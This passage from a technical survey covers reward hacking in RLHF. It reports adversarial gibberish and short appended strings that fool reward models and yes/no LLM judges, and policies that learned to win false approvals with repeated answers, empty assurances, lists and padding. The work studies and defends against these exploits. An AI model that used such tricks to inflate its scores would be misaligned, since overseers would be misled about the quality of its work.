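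A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes how activating one feature then partly activates others. If 50 irrelevant features each overlap with "quality" by 0.1, activating all of them adds 5 to the network's quality feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in small models changed their robustness, and that changing their robustness changed the amount of superposition. In a larger image classifier they showed only the second effect, and they note that researchers still disagree about the basic mechanism. This explanation still relies on the sum of many small effects, but the effects come from overlapping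 features and don't require the whole network to be linear.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring text, which did not have to be natural language, with the reward model's scores as the only feedback. They tested two versions of the search, each on 100 prompts with eight answers per prompt, and repeated the experiment on a reward model built on Qwen. The success rate is the share of answers that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

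| Answers | Llama-based model: mean score | Success rate | Qwen-based model: mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| First search | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Second search | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The winning answers were repetitive mixtures of code fragments, symbols and words from several languages. On the Llama-based model, the second search outscored GPT-5 by 26.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies odds of about 260 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

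The random-token baseline rules out the simplest explanation, that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. Random sequences are just as meaningless as the winning ones, yet they scored far below GPT-5's answers. But the baseline cannot show how rare the high-scoring region is, because 800 failures are compatible with a success rate of one in several hundred. Random inputs can fool image classifiers much more often. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed pure noise to a digit classifier, it confidently recognised a digit 98% of the time, partly because it had to divide its confidence among ten digits. With a separate yes/no output for each digit, the figure fell to 68%.

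The second search began with a mean score of −18.15 and a success rate of about 1%, then improved steadily. Some intermediate kinds of gibberish must therefore have scored better than others, so the exploit, though rare, was not an isolated peak.

Most of the score came from the end of each answer. When Zhang and colleagues cut the first search's answers short, even the first 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. The last 256 tokens raised the score from about +7 to above +30. They conclude that the exploit depends on length. Another possible explanation is that training rewarded only complete answers, so it did not push the shorter versions towards a high score.

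Ordinary training may not reach such inputs, because the search that found them went outside natural language and had no KL penalty. Suppose a policy always wrote the same 2,048 tokens of gibberish, and the starting policy gave each token a probability of one in 1,000. The KL divergence would be 2,048 × 6.9, or about 14,100. With β = 0.01, the penalty would be 141 points, far more than the 26 points gained over GPT-5's answers. The gain would exceed the penalty only if the starting policy gave the tokens a typical probability above 28%. That could happen late in a repetitive sequence, since language models predict repetition well, but it is unlikely at the start.

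### Adversarial answers in readable text

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for exploits closer to ordinary language. They trained a policy to write answers that scored above the average for ordinary answers on the target reward model but very low on a second reward model. They took this disagreement as a sign that an answer was bad.

Disagreement is a useful sign of low quality only on adversarial answers. In a test with a gold reward model, its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on adversarial ones. Penalising all disagreement during policy training would therefore add noise to the rewards for ordinary answers.

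They then attacked three leading reward models and asked people to judge the answers. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer and people preferred the alternative. For comparison, they trained a policy in the ordinary way for three times the duration that gave the best results.

| Reward model | Typical weakness | Adversarial search | Prolonged ordinary training |
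|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Nonsense in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Missing punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Even a model with 340 billion parameters was thus easy to fool. Prolonged ordinary training mostly produced decent answers with quirks such as too much formatting, so a policy can over-optimise for a long time without finding the reward model's worst errors. The success rates also depend on the judge. Llama 405B, a language model, agreed in only 24% of cases that the attack on the 70-billion-parameter model had succeeded, possibly because the adversarial answers fooled it too.

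### Training reward models on their own mistakes

Bukharin and colleagues used the adversarial answers to repair reward models. They paired each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, labelled the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. After retraining, they attacked the new reward model and repeated the process. By the end of the second round, their attack no longer worked.

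Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. In the tests with a gold reward model, the best gold score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score hardly fell after its peak. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown most of the improvement.

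The method took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too similar. The method also misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate, and a model that resists one attack may not resist others.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how far such protection carries over. They studied reward models alongside two kinds of search-engine model because all of them score texts, and an attack has clearly succeeded when a bad text outscores a good one. They either edited a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one or inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer to see whether its score rose. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained against several kinds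 of attack at once. Figures in brackets are the average number of editing steps, with each failed attack counted as 512.

| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and shuffled or repeated words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by the model's slope | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
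| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The editing attacks could test up to 256 versions of an answer at each of 512 steps, so the high success rates came from a very extensive search. Combined training made every attack harder but stopped only the last one almost completely. Plausible word swaps, which need no access to the model's internals, remained the most effective attack. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against the others. For example, the search-engine models became much more resistant to inserted sentences only when they trained on them.

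Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with 8 billion parameters on hardened and unhardened reward models. The policies trained on hardened models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. At one KL penalty setting, the judge preferred answers from the policy trained on the moderately hardened model 46.1% of the time and those from the policy trained on the unhardened model 39.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. A strongly hardened reward model fitted ordinary held-out comparisons worse than the unhardened one but produced better policies. The difference in the judge's preferences is modest, and the judge may have exploitable preferences of its own.

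*HARVE* (2026) proposes a cheaper repair that needs no retraining. It compares good answers with matched reward-hacking answers to find directions in the network's internal state that go with hacking, and then removes those directions from the weights of the linear head. If the head is the vector w and there is a single hacking direction v of length 1, the new head is

w − (w·v)v.

Moving the internal state along v then does not change the score. The edit improved robustness in tests on eight reward models while leaving most of the network unchanged. This suggests that some exploits depend on how the last layer weighs features the network already distinguishes.

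### Limits on slope

If a tiny change can raise the score a lot, an obvious remedy is to limit how steep the reward can be. A Lipschitz limit K requires

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ K × distance(x, y)

for every pair of inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such limits, explains that text needs its own measure of distance, such as the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It describes text classifiers with a limit of 1 on this measure, which guarantees that a verdict cannot change until an attacker has made a certain number of edits. For a reward model with a limit of 1 point per token, an attacker would need at least five edits to make up a deficit of 5 points.

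However, a policy writes the whole answer, so it can change far more than a few tokens. A limit of 1 point per token would allow a 2,048-token answer to gain up to 2,048 points. The limit would have to be about 0.013 points per token to rule out the 26-point lead of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish. Changing ten tokens could then move the score by at most 0.13, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 53%. Such a reward model would score an answer that names the right South African president almost the same as one that names the wrong one. The true reward can change sharply with a small edit, since one wrong name can ruin an answer.

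Randomised smoothing has a similar limitation. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, this method adds random noise to an input many times and keeps the most common verdict. If that verdict is common enough, it provably stays the same within a certain radius of the input, but the guarantee doesn't cover answers beyond that radius.

Smoothness alone does not explain a network's confident errors on adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, whose score for each class peaks at a typical example and falls smoothly with distance from it. The score of a network built from linear pieces can instead keep rising away from familiar inputs. Adversarial images still fooled the radial basis function network 55% of the time, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, and random noise never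 fooled it. However, it generalised poorly, and deeper versions were hard to train.

### Judges that answer yes or no

Judges that give only a yes or a no are also easy to fool, which suggests that smooth scores are not the main problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language-model judges on answers that were almost empty. GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of them as correct, and a model designed to check answers accepted 66.8% on one mathematics dataset. After retraining, the researchers' own judges accepted almost none.

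Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, explain that a discrete verdict offers little protection because it is derived from smooth neural scores. A judge of this type computes one score for "no" and one for "yes", both linear in its final internal state, and returns the answer with the higher score. When short, natural-looking strings replaced the whole answer, they changed the verdict on more than 90% of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. When added to the end of a wrong answer, they were much less effective, succeeding 58% of the time against the most vulnerable judge and at most 28% against the others. Strings found with a yes/no judge also raised the scores given by a 70-billion-parameter reward model that grades answers from 1 to 5.

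They also ran ordinary GRPO training without giving the policy any of these strings. In five of ten runs on one mathematics dataset and three of ten on another, the policy found ways to win false approvals and training collapsed. With a judge trained to resist the strings, none of the 20 runs collapsed. So, unlike the gibberish, some adversarial answers can turn up in normal training.

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found that short added phrases fooled LLM judges far more easily when the judges scored each answer than when they compared two answers.

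### Gradients through image rewards

Image generators give an optimiser more direct access to a reward model's errors. Pixel values are continuous, so training can compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the image and pass it back through the generator. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) used this method to produce adversarial examples from prompts for a bear, a dog and a mouse, with "cat" as the target class. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), a similar method quickly raised the reward, but the resulting images were overly detailed and full of fine-grained noise.

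Direct access to the reward model's gradient may make reward hacking easier, but hacking also happens without it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning produced unrealistic images full of artefacts under a wide range of rewards.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured the sharpness of the reward around each image, defined as the largest drop in reward that a small change to the image can cause. As they trained an image generator, sharpness correlated negatively with the scores from two other reward models (−0.80 and −0.67). Sharpness and these scores both change during training, so the correlations alone don't show that sharpness causes bad images.

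Stronger evidence comes from their remedy, which replaced each image's reward with an estimate of the lowest reward among its close neighbours. Suppose most images in an area score 5 and a narrow peak scores 10. If every image on the peak has a neighbour off it, the peak's new reward is 5 and the generator gains nothing by finding it. A broad peak keeps most of its reward. This change reduced reward hacking without retraining the reward model, which suggests that narrow peaks were part of the cause. It would not remove a broad error, such as a general preference for excessive detail.

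*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. The method steers training towards policies in flat regions of the objective, where the paper reports that reward models are more accurate. It outperformed a KL penalty in the paper's experiments, including one with rule-based rewards for mathematics, where it kept the policy from focusing too much on the format of its answers.

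## Ensembles: exploits that every member rewards

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between two reward models to find adversarial answers. An ensemble can build disagreement into the reward by lowering the score of an answer that only some members rate highly. This may remove the reward for an exploit that works on only one member, but not for one that works on all of them.

### How the combining rule shapes the score

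Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for members with scores r₁ to r_K:

- mean: (r₁ + … + r_K) / K
- minimum: the lowest of r₁ to r_K
- variance penalty: mean − λ × variance across members

The number λ sets how strongly the third rule penalises disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance, and also try the median.

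If every member is linear, the mean is linear too, and the optimiser still runs to an extreme. The minimum of linear members is concave, meaning that it never falls below a straight line between two of its own points. Each member is at least as high as the minimum at both points and, being linear, stays on or above that line between them, so the lowest member does too. The minimum can therefore peak between the extremes, where two members cross. Suppose that one member scores an answer of length x as 2x and another scores it as 9 − x. Their minimum peaks at x = 3, with a score of 6, while their mean, 4.5 + 0.5x, keeps rising with length.

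Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean of linear members also gives a concave score. However, a penalty on disagreement can rank answer B below answer A even when every member scores B higher. For example, if three members score A as 1, 1 and 1 and B as 2, 2 and 11, the mean minus the standard deviation is 1 for A and 0.76 for B. This reversal can't happen with the mean or the minimum.

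Averaging decision trees gives smaller steps. In the toy example, any threshold between 1 and 2 fits the data. Suppose three trees put their upper thresholds at 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. Their average climbs from 5 to 8 in three steps of 1 instead of a single jump of 3. With a tiny penalty on length, the optimiser stops at 1.75, where true quality is 7.44, compared with 6.75 at the single tree's threshold of 1.5. But the average is still flat from 1.75 to 10, because no tree has a threshold there.

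Members also need a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. If one member scored every answer 100 points higher than the others did, that member would have no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

### The ensemble in the toy example

Suppose three piecewise-linear members pass exactly through the training points at x = 0, 1 and 2. Beyond x = 2, where the data end, they continue with different slopes. The table shows where the optimiser ends up under each rule for two sets of slopes, with true quality in brackets.

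| Combining rule | Slopes 3, 1 and −2 | Slopes 3, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 (−40) | 10 (−40) |
| Median | 10 (−40) | 10 (−40) |
| Minimum | 2 (8) | 10 (−40) |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 (8) | 10 (−40) |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.16 (8.3) | 5 (5) |

In the first ensemble, one member's downward slope is enough to stop an optimiser of the minimum score at the edge of the data. In the second, every member's score rises, though at different rates, so optimising the minimum also leads to 10.

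The last two rules differ because standard deviation and variance grow at different rates. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance from the data, as does the mean's gain, so the penalty either outweighs the gain immediately or never does. The variance grows with the square of the distance, so its penalty eventually overtakes any linear gain, at a distance that depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, the optimiser would go to 10 on the second ensemble under this rule too. If all three members had a slope of 3, the variance would be zero and no value of λ would help.

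### Errors that averaging leaves behind

If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance by 40%, and infinitely many members would reduce it by only 50%. The remaining half is error that the members share.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal reason to average the rewards from an ensemble. It proves that if a proxy is close to the gold reward on the starting policy's outputs, the gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the gold reward. It also derives how quickly the ensemble's average converges. The argument helps only to the extent that the average approaches the gold reward, and errors shared by the ensemble's members prevent this.

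*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that judges with related training data, architectures and preference signals add less information than their number of votes suggests. It also cites work by Chen showing that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose that three judges each wrongly approve half of all bad answers, and that the errors of any two are independent. The share of bad answers that all three approve might be an eighth, a quarter or zero. This share matters because an optimiser searches for answers that all three approve.

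### Two experiments with different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate over-optimisation. They adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of answers. In the main runs, they trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on identical data, varying only the fine-tuning seed, which sets the scoring head's initial weights and the order of the data. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

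In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across members or penalising their variance reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance significantly. With noisy labels, the variance across members grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy was trained on the mean reward, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests the policy trained on the mean was moving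 towards answers that only some members overrated.

Coste and colleagues argue that taking the minimum score across the ensemble prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. The minimum is then no higher than the true reward, but it can still rise while the true reward falls. An optimiser would choose an answer with a true reward of 5 and a minimum score of 4 over one with a true reward of 10 and a minimum score of 2.

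Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. They used human preferences and compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all the members start from the same pretrained network. In a pretraining ensemble, each starts from a network pretrained with a different seed, which takes far more compute but produces more varied members.

In one test, reward models with 3 billion parameters picked summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-n, and a larger reward model compared the picks with the starting policy's summaries. When the ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, the picks won 90% of the time with a pretraining ensemble and 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The choice of combining rule mattered little, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse than the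 other rules.

In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell as training continued. This happened most with single reward models and least with pretraining ensembles. A language-model judge not trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can therefore miss exploits that the ensemble rewards.

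Several exploits survived even in pretraining ensembles with the mean as the combining rule:

- The share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, it was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the trained policy went far beyond any length that was typical of the data.
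- Summaries of news articles, which the researchers optimised for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so the members all rewarded the same shortcut.

The two experiments could detect different things. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model defines the true reward, so if it favours lists, writing more lists counts as an improvement. Their label noise was also random, so it did not favour any particular feature. Human errors are less random. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that tired or confused judges may fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points and politeness. Such judgements push every member in the same direction. Coste and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that ensembles reduce errors that vary between members, but weaker evidence about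 errors introduced by human judges.

### Why members agree far from the data

Each member's score can be split into three parts:

rᵢ(x) = true reward + b(x) + vᵢ(x),

where b is the error that all the members share and vᵢ is the error specific to member i. The standard deviation across members depends only on the vᵢ, so a penalty on disagreement has no effect on b, however large it is.

The members are likely to share errors because they learn from the same comparisons. If the data contain no very long answers, every member has to extrapolate from the same shorter ones. In the toy example, quality rises throughout the data, so the reward from any member that continues the trend will keep rising. A different seed may change the slope without changing its sign. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but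 underestimate it far from the training data. They suggest that the policy can move to regions where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

In their experiments, the reward models' rankings of new outputs still became less similar as training on the summaries continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the models had different pretraining. Members can therefore disagree about many answers while all scoring longer ones higher. Averaging their scores cancels much of the disagreement but leaves the preference for length.

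Even a very large ensemble has this problem if its members lack the same information. Liu and colleagues' robust training over linear rewards is like taking the minimum over infinitely many members, but missing features still weakened it.

### Four evaluators that failed together

Models from different developers should vary more than copies of one model with different seeds. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested such a group on school mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write solutions. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator, which was not given the right answer, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

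When the model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that it was the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the solutions were wrong.

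A weak combining rule doesn't easily explain this failure, because when log-probabilities are averaged, one evaluator's low probability greatly reduces the reward. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to using a probability of 0.31. A solution therefore needs high probabilities from nearly all the evaluators to earn a high reward, and the policy still found wrong solutions that met this requirement.

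A small amount of new information helped more than the extra evaluators. When the researchers included the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

### Combining models inside one network

To save compute, designers can combine the members before scoring begins. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that in PPO training, one network with three linear heads achieved a gold score similar to that of three separate models. The combining rule is especially important in this design. If h is the network's internal state and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the heads' weights, then

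(w₁·h + w₂·h + w₃·h)/3 = ((w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/3)·h.

The mean of three linear heads is itself a linear head, so averaging them gives the same range of possible shapes as an ordinary reward model. Taking their minimum or penalising their variance gives a shape that a single linear head cannot have. Training three heads may still improve the network they share, but all of them miss any feature that the network's internal state does not represent.

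Ramé and colleagues average the models' weights instead of their scores. They start several reward models from the same pretrained network and fine-tune them with different learning rates, dropout rates and data orders. They then average each weight across the models to get one network that runs as fast as a single member. This would normally fail for unrelated networks, but the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned ones close enough that blending two gives a network whose accuracy is at least the average of theirs, weighted in the same proportions.

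Weight averaging can suppress the quirks of individual members more strongly than score averaging. Suppose a quirk's effect on the score is the product of two weights, one in each of two layers. If both weights are 1 in one of ten models and 0 in the other nine, averaging the scores leaves 10% of the effect, while averaging the weights leaves 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. This fits Ramé and colleagues' finding that weight averaging reduces the memorisation of wrong labels, while score averaging preserves it.

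By the same calculation, if all ten models have learned to reward length with both weights equal to 1, the averaged network rewards length just as strongly, so weight averaging cannot remove this exploit. In Ramé and colleagues' summarisation experiments, a policy trained on a weight-averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the reward from a separate control model and delayed that reward's later collapse. But the method requires shared pretraining, so it cannot use the differently pretrained members that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

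*UMM-RM* makes eight copies of some of the language model's layers, and the copies specialise during training. One copy is always active, and the network learns which of the other seven to use for each token. After training, the method merges the copies into one, with 75% of the weight on the copy that was always active.

A language-model judge compared policies trained on this merged model with policies trained on ordinary four-member ensembles, all built on a 1.1-billion-parameter language model. The table shows results for the version that used six of the seven optional copies at a time.

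| Ensemble rule | Merged model wins | Ties | Ensemble wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The advantage over the mean is small, and a version that used four copies at a time lost to the mean 17.1% of the time and won 11.8%. The clearer benefit is speed. The four-member ensemble took 4.04 times as long as a single reward model to score a batch, while the merged model took no longer than a single one. The merged model's gold score still fell after peaking, but it stayed well above that of an ordinary reward model.

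### Averaging over random dropout

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model, offers another cheap source of variety. A reward that changes at every training step might seem harder to exploit than a fixed one. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show why this alone does not help. Let u describe which parts of the reward model are off, and let r_u(x) be the resulting score of image x. Because u does not depend on the image, the expected reward is

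E_x[E_u[r_u(x)]] = E_x[r̃(x)], where r̃(x) = E_u[r_u(x)].

The function r̃ no longer depends on u, so it is a fixed reward with its own highest-scoring images. In the toy example, scoring each answer with a randomly chosen member gives the same expected reward as the mean, so the best length is still 10 for the ensemble with slopes 3, 1 and −2. Jena and colleagues use this result to explain why image generators still collapsed in earlier experiments with dropout rates above 95%.

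They also prove that reward hacking is inevitable without restraints on the optimiser, by which they mean that the generator loses variety and produces only the highest-scoring images. A perfect reward would have the same effect, so the theorem does not show that the images must be bad. The images that score highest under the averaged reward could also be better than those that score highest under the original, just as the mean of several models can be better than one of them.

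*Rubric Dropout* applies the idea to lists of criteria. At each training step, it removes a random share of a rubric's criteria and scores all 16 answers in a GRPO group on the rest. Averaged over these random removals, the reward is essentially the original one. For example, if an answer meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria and the method keeps five at random, the answer's average score is still 70%. The method improved results nonetheless. The table shows the gold score averaged over steps 400 to 600, after it had peaked in the 8-billion-parameter runs without dropout.

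| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the largest science runs, the gold score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. When the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs without dropout and with 50% dropout to two passes through the data, the gap between them remained.

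Since the average reward barely changes, the benefit probably comes from the noise that dropout adds to training. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k and δ_k the difference between an answer's mark on it and the group's average mark. If each criterion has a probability f of removal, the variance that dropout adds to the answer's advantage, before GRPO rescales it, is

f(1 − f) × Σ w_k² δ_k².

Suppose two answers have the same total advantage of 1, but one gets it from a single criterion and the other gets 0.1 from each of ten. With f = 0.5, the variance is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.025 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce a broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Dropping criteria would not protect against a phrase that makes the judge approve every criterion,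 since that phrase works whichever criteria remain.

Near-duplicate criteria cause a milder version of the same problem. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing, removing each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The Block Dropout variant groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across all six combinations of model size and subject.

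Some of these gains may be due to chance, because nearly every setting has only one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which has two runs per method. Its runs with ordinary dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, and the second is no better than training without dropout. Block Dropout's 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with that weaker run, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to less than one point. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science model are more convincing, since they are about twice the difference between the two ordinary-dropout runs.

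## Experiments that change only the shape of the output

Transforming a trained reward model's score before the optimiser receives it changes the shape of the reward while keeping the training data, the features and the model's mistakes the same. This is a cleaner experiment than most of the comparisons so far, which changed more than the shape. For example, Bewley and colleagues' trees and neural networks learned different rewards from the same flights, and an ensemble adds whole models.

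Rounding, or discretisation, replaces the scores with a few levels. Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit itself. Both change the gaps between scores and create ties. Squashing passes the score through a smooth curve that flattens out, such as the sigmoid. It preserves the ranking of answers, so it can affect training only through the gaps between scores.

### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

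Suppose eight answers to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model gives four of them 8.00 and the other four 8.01. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose a higher-scoring answer over a lower-scoring one 50.25% of the time, which is practically a tie. But GRPO ignores the scale of the scores within a group, so it still gives the lower-scoring answers an advantage of −1 and the higher-scoring ones +1.

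*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Dividing a prompt's scores by their standard deviation gives every prompt the same total weight, whether its answers differ a lot or hardly at all. If the noise has a variance of 1 and true quality has a variance of 9, noise accounts for 10% of the variance in the advantages. If the answers are equally good, noise accounts for all of the variance. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a corresponding lower bound on the gradient's mean squared error, which quadruples when the spread of the rewards halves and the amount of noise stays the same.

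The 2025 paper also tested leaving out the division as a remedy. Without it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a Bradley-Terry reward won 52.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for answer length, compared with 48.7% under standard GRPO. The division made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact right-or-wrong verdicts.

Rounding to the nearest tenth would also solve the problem in the example, since all eight answers would score 8.0. But scores of 8.04 and 8.06 would become 8.0 and 8.1, which GRPO would again turn into −1 and +1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that when one answer in a group of eight is a single level above the rest, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the step between levels. One success among seven failures gives the same advantages, which are slightly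 smaller than the figures given earlier for that case because the paper uses the sample standard deviation. Rounding therefore makes false differences rarer under GRPO. If the gap between levels is ten times the gap between two scores, a threshold falls between the scores about one time in ten. When it does, the false difference counts as much as it would without rounding.

### Ranking well and still being oversensitive

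Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. They propose two measures, both of which treat a gap of up to ε as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores more than ε above the worse one.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity.

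In one example, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both names are correct. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies odds of about 66 million to one in favour of Djokovic. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah. Another reward model, ArmoRM, had a discriminative ability of 58.3% and a specificity of only 18.7% on eight candidate names.

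A reward model can be oversensitive even if it ranks every good answer above every bad one. Let true quality u take whole-number values, and let the score be

r = s × u + d + error,

where s and d are constants and the error is always smaller than s/2 in size. The scores for each level of quality then fall in a separate band of width s, so a better answer always outranks a worse one. Within a band, however, the scores vary continuously, and two equally good answers almost never tie. With ε = 0, discriminative ability is 100% and specificity is zero.

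A larger tolerance helps only up to a point. If the errors are uniformly distributed and the tolerance is a fraction t of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − t²/2 and specificity is t(2 − t). Their average peaks at 5/6, when t = 2/3. If there are only two levels of quality, one threshold between the bands gives 100% on both measures. But a threshold through the middle of a band gives equally good answers different scores half the time, and those scores differ by a whole step.

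Real errors are more likely to make the bands overlap, so Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors, for which rounding reduces discriminative ability. If two levels of quality are two standard deviations of the error apart, the raw score ranks 92% of unequal pairs correctly, while a threshold midway between the levels puts only 71% in the right order. However, the threshold raises specificity from zero to 73%. They prove that the average of the two measures is always higher with the threshold, but a designer who rarely sees equally good answers may care more about discriminative ability.

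### Using dropout to find the levels

In practice nobody knows where the bands are. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores are effectively equal with a method called reward clustering:

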